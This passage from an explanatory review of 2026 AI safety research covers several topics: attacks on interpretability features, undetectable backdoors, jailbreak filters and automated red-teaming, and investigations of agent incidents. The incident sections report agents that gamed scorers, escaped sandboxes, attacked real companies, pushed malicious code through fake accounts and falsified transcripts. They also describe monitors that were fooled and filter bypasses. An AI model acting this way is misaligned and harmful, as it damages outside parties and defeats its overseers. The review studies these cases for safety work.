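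The paper recommends that researchers report how well an explanation fits and how much it varies with the data and random settings. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report them all. These checks can require little computation, because some comparisons need only shuffled labels or one randomised block of layers. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for others to test.

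### Attacks on replacement networks

Statistical checks like these cover typical inputs, while *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) considers the worst case. The paper studies replacement networks, which are readable stand-ins for part of a language model. Sparse autoencoders are one kind. Another is the transcoder, which approximates a layer's output from that layer's input, using a few readable features. Auditors read the replacement's features and treat them as a description of the model.

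To test whether these features survive a change of wording, Ladner and Althoff chose a word in a sentence and rewrote the words before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the model's activations at the chosen word for every version, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. An automated attack then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. Their measure of overlap is

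J = (features in both lists) / (features in either list).

Two lists of 20 features that share ten contain 30 distinct features, so J is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in each model's worst layer for sparse autoencoders, with the approximate number of features that remained.

| Model | One synonym | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 (9 of 20) | 0.05 (2 of 20) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.12 (4 of 20) |
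| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 (14 of 20) | 0.33 (10 of 20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 (14 of 20) | 0.30 (9 of 20) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 (15 of 20) | 0.33 (10 of 20) |

The paper's headline figures, drops of 73% and 95%, both come from GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of these models. The attack also had more freedom than a person typing a prompt, because many points in the box don't correspond to any real sentence. In the paper's main example, an auditor reads four biological features in a request to culture a sample. The attack removes all four at a point in the box, but the paper doesn't show that any actual rewording would do the same. The features may also have changed because the model's computation changed. Replacing one word with a synonym altered the model's predicted next word 21% of the time.

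The formal part of the paper limits how far a replacement can be from the model. If M is the layer, T the transcoder and H the box, the method finds a number δ such that, in every coordinate,

|M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H.

For an autoencoder, M(h) is h. Ladner and Althoff prove that the calculation never gives a δ that is too small. The calculation passes ranges through the layers, much like the proofs for image classifiers. The theorem gives a way to check one layer on one box of inputs, but it does not imply that interpretation must fail.

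A similar calculation can certify individual features. It finds the lowest value a feature can take in the box and the highest value each of the others can take. If fewer than 20 others can reach that lowest value, the feature is certain to stay in the top 20. A trustworthy interpretation needs both this guarantee and a small δ, because a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but unfaithful. The paper doesn't specify how small δ must be. Even a faithful replacement may have no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

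Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to keep δ small, which reduced the certified limit by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, 14 on average instead of 74. But they could certify only two or three of the top 20 features, which they think is probably because GPT-2 itself is fragile. If so, certified interpretations will require more robust models, which is a reason to do some robustness work first. Certifying a whole model is further off, because the boxes they can handle are still too small to link one layer's guarantee to the next.

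### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor, both assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any practical amount of time. Modern encryption relies on the same kind of assumption.

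The first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the model with the backdoor behaves differently from the original, so red-teaming would fail however skilled the testers were. The company can also make the backdoor survive further training. By itself, this result favours looking inside models, because the backdoor is hidden only from people who cannot see the weights.

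The second result removes that advantage for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features (a fixed set of random waves) and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The company follows the normal training procedure but rigs the random numbers it uses. Even someone with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell the rigged model from a clean one. No practical interpretability tool can tell them apart either, since a tool is also a computation.

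Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that it is sometimes possible to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see. In the simplest case, the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the user does the following:

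1. Choose two random inputs on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each one, taken alone, is an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers to those two inputs.
3. Draw a straight line through the two answers and extend it to x*.
4. Repeat this many times and take the median.

For example, if the two inputs are one and two steps from x* and the answers are 5 and 7, the estimate for x* is 3. The company may have corrupted the model's answers at x* and everywhere near it, but the user never queries the model at those points. Randomised smoothing uses the model's answers at nearby points, so it can fail against this kind of attack.

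The user only has to check that the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, rather than trust it. The basic method assumes that the true relationship is nearly linear, but other versions cover polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no variables, including shallow decision trees. The basic method also magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer to within 1.

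Together, these papers are the best theoretical support for the premise that people can harden a system without understanding it. They describe a fault that no practical inspection can find, and a kind of defence that can work without any inspection. However, the proof about inspecting weights doesn't cover current language models, because they are not single-layer networks. The defence doesn't cover them either, because there is no reason to think that the right reply to a prompt is close to a linear function or a simple polynomial. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether the approach can work for broader kinds of real data.

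The sleeper agents are evidence for the other side, since simple probes detected backdoors that safety training had failed to remove. But nobody had used cryptography to hide these backdoors, so they were probably much easier to detect than one planted by a determined attacker.

### Errors in robustness evaluations

Robustness tests have also misled people. Many image defences that seemed to work failed against better attacks. The 2022 backdoor paper describes a more serious possibility. If a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, someone who could plant an undetectable backdoor in it could produce a classifier that looked just as robust but had an adversarial example for every input. Certificates from randomised smoothing would still be valid, but the attacker may have chosen the labels they certify.

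Demanding proof of robustness from interpretability tools but not from ordinary tests would be inconsistent. How reliable a tool needs to be depends on its use. If it suggests where an auditor should look, and the auditor then checks for the fault in the model's behaviour, a wrong explanation mostly wastes time. A report that the tool found no faults needs much stronger support if it helps justify a release.

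## Jailbreak safeguards: filters, probes and withheld releases

Decisions about releasing a model also depend on what its users might do with it. A model with no hidden objective can still help somebody make a biological weapon if a prompt gets past its refusals. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built filters to prevent this, and some newer ones use the model's activations.

### The argument from misuse

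Aidan O'Gara, who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that misuse makes robustness a safety problem, whatever a model's own aims are:

1. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the refusals give way under attack.
3. After a decade of research, even the best image classifiers still fail often under attack, so nobody should expect an easy solution.
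4. Some methods do help, so more people should work on the problem.

The evidence for the second step included success rates that depended heavily on the attack. One automated method got harmful behaviour from GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts and from Claude 2 in only 2.1%. Another succeeded in 42.5% of attempts against GPT-4 and 61.0% against Claude 2. Anyone who had tested the models with only the first method would have thought Claude 2 was nearly safe.

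This argument applies whether or not models are opaque, but only if the most dangerous models' weights stay private and criminals can still send prompts to them. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing. Kolter (2025), who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, similarly stresses in *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* that developers need to be able to enforce their policies strictly as AI becomes more powerful.

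O'Gara did not think robustness should come first. In the forum discussion that followed, O'Gara suggested that it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work. O'Gara worried that the field had concentrated on a few topics, mainly mechanistic interpretability and ways of supervising AI on difficult work, and that these topics could not absorb all the people who would soon join the field.

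Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* raises a different objection, that other safeguards seem considerably easier to achieve than very high robustness. For biological weapons, it assumes amateurs would need hundreds or thousands of answers from a model. A developer could leave the relevant biology out of its main model's training data and sell access to a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had proved their identity. A would-be terrorist would then struggle to open many accounts and would risk prosecution. These measures could reduce the danger even if jailbreaks still worked. They would help much less if a few good answers were enough, and they do nothing about models with public weights.

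### Filters trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also assume that amateurs need many answers. Their filters, built at Anthropic, target universal jailbreaks, which get detailed help on nearly every question in a subject. An amateur usually can't tell whether an answer is correct, and making a weapon takes many steps, so an occasional answer would be of limited use.

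They train the filters as follows.

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with scaling up production of restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests of every kind on the list, along with answers to them.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
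4. Two classifiers, which are themselves language models, learn from these examples and from a large pool of harmless conversations.

One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer while the guarded model is still writing it, so that users don't have to wait for the complete text. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If these estimates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the filter stops the answer at the first token t where

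max(p₁, …, p_t) > c,

with c as the threshold. If c is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65, the answer stops at the third token. The classifier learns partly from this running maximum because, once the filter has stopped an answer, a lower estimate later on makes no difference.

Both classifiers work only from text, so they are black-box safeguards. People can read the constitution to see what the filters are meant to block, but nobody has to understand how either classifier or the guarded model reaches its output.

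### What the tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. It invited 405 people to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they report the total as over 3,000 hours.

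None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unrestricted model's, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. Some of the highest-scoring reports seem to have exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so their scores may overstate how useful they would be to a criminal.

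But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. Anthropic then built a much less restrictive version and tested it with computer-generated attacks.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 people | 5,681 automated attempts of kinds left out of training |
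| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate under 5%, compared with 86% without filters |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Added computation | More than the improved version | 23.7% |

The most impressive attack test and the most practical filters therefore come from different systems. The bug bounty is good evidence that filters can resist determined people if the number of refusals doesn't matter. The improved version was tested against programs working from a fixed stock of techniques, while people can adapt when an attack fails, so it is good evidence mainly that filters can be practical to deploy.

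A success rate under 5% would still let somebody through quite often. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one harmful answer. That is why universality matters. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process that has N steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, matching the best participant's six out of ten, the chance of getting one for every step is

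0.6^N.

This is about 0.6% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 20. The model is meant only as an illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and attackers can try again or look up the missing parts elsewhere.

The increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was more noticeable among people asking about chemistry. Even at a rate this low, most refusals can be false alarms, because real attempts to make weapons are so rare. Suppose ten conversations in a million are real attempts. The filter might catch nine or ten of them while refusing 3,800 harmless conversations, or about 400 for each real attempt. Most users can put up with an occasional refusal, but the company could not treat each refusal as evidence of a crime.

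Filters can also fail for reasons that have little to do with machine learning. One participant in the bug bounty appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an engineering mistake that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful content. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026) described a larger lapse. Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, so making them more robust would not have helped.

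### Probes that screen live traffic

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe takes much less because it uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, a linear probe on one layer needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the model needs about nine billion. The probe learns one score from labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features without labels.

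In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) added probes to Anthropic's safeguards. They also developed classifiers that judge a prompt and its answer together and classifiers that work in two stages. People from FAR.AI and the British and American government AI institutes tested versions of the system.

Screening traffic in two stages can save money. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expensive classifier adds 25% to the cost of running the model. If a cheaper first check passes on only the most suspicious 1% of traffic, the expensive classifier adds just 0.25%. If it then blocks a tenth of what it receives, users see refusals in 0.1% of conversations. But the second stage never examines what the first stage misses, so an attacker who learns to fool the cheaper check doesn't have to fool the expensive one. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and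 the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

Google DeepMind's experience shows how that could happen without an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes needed far less compute than language-model monitors, but probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. This is a serious weakness in a coding assistant, because users often paste in large amounts of text.

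Long prompts can make a probe less reliable. Suppose a probe scores every token and takes the average, and that harmful tokens score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.01. If 100 tokens in a 200-token prompt are harmful, the average is 0.46. If the same 100 tokens are in a 100,000-token prompt, the average is 0.011, close to that of a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless 200-token prompt has a 0.2% chance of setting off a false alarm, and a harmless 100,000-token prompt has a 63% chance.

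*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a later probe system for the same kind of misuse. A language model labels the probe's training data, so the probe may learn that model's mistakes. The study excludes unlabelled passages from both training and evaluation, which would make the measured accuracy too high if those passages tend to be the ambiguous ones. The system also enforces one fixed policy on one model, and extending it to biological weapons would require new data and a new policy.

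### A white-box filter without a full explanation

These filters partly support each side of the dispute. The first Constitutional Classifiers support the premise that people can harden a system without understanding it, since they cut the success rate of automated attacks by more than 80 percentage points using only text. But developers then used the model's activations to reduce the compute the protection needed, so postponing all white-box research would have delayed robustness work too.

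Probes require only modest interpretability. A probe's developers have to choose which activations to read and collect labelled examples, but they don't have to know what else those activations represent or how the model uses them. The probe might respond to a user's intention to attack a computer, or mostly to the vocabulary attackers use. If the two usually occur together, the filter works either way, but if the probe responds to vocabulary, a security teacher who uses the same words might get a refusal.

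DeepMind found this weakness by testing on longer prompts, though a better understanding of what a probe responds to might help developers predict such failures before users run into them. The probes do not support Amodei's suggestion that looking inside a model might make it possible to block all jailbreaks. They recognise requests similar to their training examples, and an attacker can look for requests that are different enough.

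Researchers examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial images, some of which read the image classifier's activations, and found new attacks that evaded all ten. Probes on language models might be evaded too, though users of a commercial model have a harder task because they can't see its activations or calculate how to change the probe's score. They can still learn something each time the filter blocks or allows a prompt, but the company can watch for people who keep trying.

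These results cover people who misuse a model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* leaves open the separate problem of a model that tries to evade its own monitor. It also suggests studying whether probe scores could guide training. Training on the scores could make models less harmful, but it carries the risk that FAR.AI and Amodei saw in training on the results of interpretability tools.

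### Automated attacks overtake the bug bounties

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined, and had "moderate confidence" that it could do so by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal because it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could imitate with a bounty, including large teams working for governments.

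Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with Anvil, an automated system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards (Skye and Eam, 2026, *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*). Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed less than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

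According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), people in one of the bounties worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The article also reports a separate test in which Anvil sent 435 requests before it first got a model to leak a substantial part of its private reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. Anvil also got past the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model it tried, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each.

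In nearly every comparison, an automated search could find in two days a worse jailbreak than skilled people had found in hundreds of hours. This doesn't overturn the 2025 bounty's result, because that bounty tested different filters and a more severe jailbreak isn't necessarily a universal one. But it does suggest that bounties in which people find little are less reassuring than they seem, including the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak in 2025.

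The Anvil result is discouraging about the filters, but it supports the robustness-first premise that people can test a system thoroughly without explaining it. Anvil also speeds up the most demanding part of the work, if finding attacks takes more resources than learning to resist them, as it did with KataGo. But finding jailbreaks faster doesn't guarantee that the repairs will hold against the next variation, and the repairs to KataGo often didn't. Criminals will also be able to automate their searches as capable models become easier to get.

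### The release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause is the clearest case so far of a company treating robustness as a condition for release. It also fits the argument from misuse, since Anthropic is holding the models back because of what users might do with them.

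Robustness therefore seems to be the bottleneck for one decision, whether Anthropic offers its newest models to everyone. Anthropic could block far more today by lowering its filters' thresholds, as it did with the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but few customers would pay for a model that refused so often. It needs filters that catch more attacks without refusing more harmless requests, and these could come from more training data, better probes or a better understanding of what the probes detect.

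Pausing general release is also an alternative to robustness. A company can still give the model to selected customers whose identity it knows, much as Redwood Research proposed for biology. This reduces the number of possible attackers without making the model harder to jailbreak. The value of the pause depends on how long other developers take to offer similar abilities, and it would fall sharply if one of them published the weights of an equally capable model.

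Anthropic announced a second delay on the same day, for different reasons. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Better jailbreak filters would not have removed that delay. Amodei also wants laws that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Under such a law, weak filters could delay one model and poor alignment the next.

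Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly separates misuse from loss of control. In that account, the risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how developers test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, robustness is more urgent for misuse, and interpretability matters more for loss of control.

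Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the second problem, alignment, is much further from a solution. The group doesn't think developers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, filters could be the reason a model stays unreleased this winter even though alignment takes longest to solve, and research funders would have good reason not to set priorities by the release schedule.

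## Incident investigations and risk reports in 2026

In the most serious AI incidents of 2026, testers had switched off the misuse filters to find out what the models could do. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August that AI agents had reached other people's computers during these tests of their hacking ability. To judge how dangerous the models were and why they had acted as they did, investigators relied much more on written records than on the models' internal activations.

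### Agents that reached outside systems

The largest incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They did the work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during six days at OpenAI's offices.

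1. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were not supposed to be able to contact one another. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible.
2. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents joined in.
3. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the "flags", secret strings that prove an agent has completed its task. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags.
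4. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade, so the flags from step 3 would have been enough.

Anthropic then searched its own records and described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth that the first search had missed. In all four, an outside partner had built the exercise and the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

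| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's live database | They were simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target shut down | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
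| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | They were real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried eight times to abandon a task it had made impossible, then broke into an outside system | They were part of the exercise |

The UK institute's case differed because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

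### What containment would have prevented

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. People can disconnect a model from the internet without understanding it, which supports the premise that they can prevent harm without explaining behaviour. But containment differs from robustness because it only limits the damage when a model misbehaves.

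According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the repository software. There had been warnings, since agents had used the repository to communicate in May and had caused an outage in early July. After the escape, OpenAI strengthened its security, but agents escaped again in September and it paused training for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Containment therefore has to withstand a capable attacker too, and some useful work, such as web research, requires giving an agent outside access.

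Monitoring could have provided a second layer of protection. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitors of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors weren't running during the tests.

Anthropic checked its monitors against the transcripts of its three main incidents. The cyber filters that it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, although nobody can fully explain how those filters work. A different set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three. The monitor accepted the model's persuasive written claim that its targets were simulated.

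### Why the models carried on

Anthropic first said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents came from the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. Correct configurations and accurate prompts should prevent a repeat if the models made an honest mistake, but if they would have continued even knowing the systems were real, they could do the same in other settings.

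In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the first explanation, mainly because of experiments with the transcripts. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. The model could recognise the evidence, but it had interpreted it differently during the task.

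Anthropic also edited the transcripts and reran the model from chosen points. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. An explicit statement that the connection led to a live host on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route to publication, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

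Reminders about the scope of the task worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also contributed to its biased reading of the evidence.

The same method pointed to different causes in the other models:

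- Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. It had apparently assumed that it had permission.
- The internal research model abandoned its task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target, once Anthropic gave it a command for doing so without penalty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among its explanations.

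In the original run, the internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. The original transcript alone would have made the model seem much more cautious than it was.

These experiments need the transcripts and the ability to run the model, but not its activations. They have weaknesses, because each rerun starts partway through an attack and language models graded most of the results. They still explain a good deal about what influenced the models, which counts against the idea that we can learn a model's reasons only by examining its internals.

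It is hard to show whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. When Anthropic interrupted the model to ask whether it might be causing real harm, it said that it might 13% of the time, or 27% of the time if told that the operators would not see its answer. Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools. The natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and the T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average one that comes before a given word.

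The T-lens showed signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparison text. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested the environment was real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model referred to it as simulated. They also suggested the model was rationalising in 4% of 2,430 answers in which it denied causing harm. But Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe what the answer says.

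Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts, which seems right. The 44 steps would be more informative if researchers knew how often the autoencoder's output indicates a real environment when the model is in a simulated one. Activations are most valuable when a model's own account is in doubt, as it is here, but the tools only slightly supported a suspicion that the transcripts had already raised.

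Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Wijk and colleagues also relied mainly on transcripts, although agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. According to The Decoder, METR wants to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data in future investigations of root causes. Access to training data could help explain the biased reasoning, for which Anthropic's assessment found no single root cause.

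Behavioural evidence also left unclear whether the problem had improved. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests.

### How a safety case works

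Investigators can reconstruct an incident afterwards, but someone who approves a test or a release has to judge the risk in advance. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) explain how engineers do this with a safety case. The engineers start with a main claim, such as "this hacking test will not harm anyone outside the company". They argue for it by breaking it into smaller and smaller claims, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. They also state their assumptions and the conditions in which the main claim holds.

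For the hacking test, the argument might be that outsiders are harmed only if three protections all fail. The 2026 incidents provided evidence against each protection.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What the incidents revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach outside systems | Attempts by testers to break out | An open connection at Anthropic's partner and an unknown software flaw at OpenAI |
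| Monitors would stop an agent that got out | Trials on recorded attacks | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were off, and one of Anthropic's would have believed the agent |
| The model would hold back | Alignment tests before release | Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within its scope |

A capable and persistent agent makes all of these protections more likely to fail, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem for backup systems.

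Their framework also helps to explain what understanding a component adds to a clean test record. Suppose that assessors have confidence θ that a component never fails, perhaps because they have verified its design. If they are wrong, it fails with some unknown probability p on each use. After n trials without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

(1 − θ)q(1 − q) / (θ + (1 − θ)q), where q = (1 − p)^n.

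Whatever the value of p, this can't exceed about 17% if θ is 0.5, or 2.6% if θ is 0.9. If θ is zero, the formula gives no useful limit. The same test record therefore justifies much more confidence when there are good reasons to trust the design, provided that future uses resemble the trials. Engineers can often justify a high θ for a simple switch that cuts off a network connection, but nobody can currently do so for a large language model.

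Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems, use similar reasoning in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They write that conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the opaque component as little as possible and surround it with simpler protections, some of which engineers can assure by established methods. Zhao and colleagues describe one such design, in which a simple, formally verified classifier takes over whenever the main one has low confidence.

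Bloomfield and Rushby share the robustness-first argument's premise about opacity, but they mainly propose protecting what surrounds the model instead of hardening the model itself. They acknowledge that this approach has limits. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which itself requires machine learning. A simple switch can block all of an agent's internet access, but a guard that allows only legitimate use has to classify what the agent is doing, and is likely to be another opaque model.

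### Whether the decision-maker understands

A safety case can look convincing even if the person relying on it doesn't understand it, especially when people are in a hurry or AI has written much of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose directly assessing that person's understanding of the decision, the system in its setting and the safety argument. This understanding doesn't necessarily include the network's internals. The proposal builds on Assurance 2.0, a method for developing safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2021.

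They first ask whether the safety case itself supports sufficient understanding:

- Do its parts fit together and survive attempts to refute them?
- Does it rest on evidence?
- Are its simplifications accurate enough for this decision?
- Does it agree with what people know from elsewhere, and explain any disagreement?

The decision-maker then has to show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to fill the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

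By this standard, how much a model's opacity matters depends on the safety argument. The decision-maker can approve the test without knowing why the agent acts if the argument is that a sealed environment will contain it whatever it does. But if the argument relies on the agent choosing not to attack real companies, they need to understand its reasons.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, so the team examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. It covered use inside Google and, as the team read it, harms above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team could not make a case for general use, so it restricted the agent to product development. It also used the dependability view to identify extra controls, and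 changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence.

The method clearly changed the decision, at least on paper, but this was a role-playing exercise by a small team over 12 weeks. The participants lacked evidence that the new controls would work, and they designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't run them.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output (Article 13), and to be accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15). Article 13 does not require anyone to reverse-engineer a network. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built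 into regulated products.

### Safety through limited capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, much like a safety case. It claims, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive problems. It concludes that the overall risk is low.

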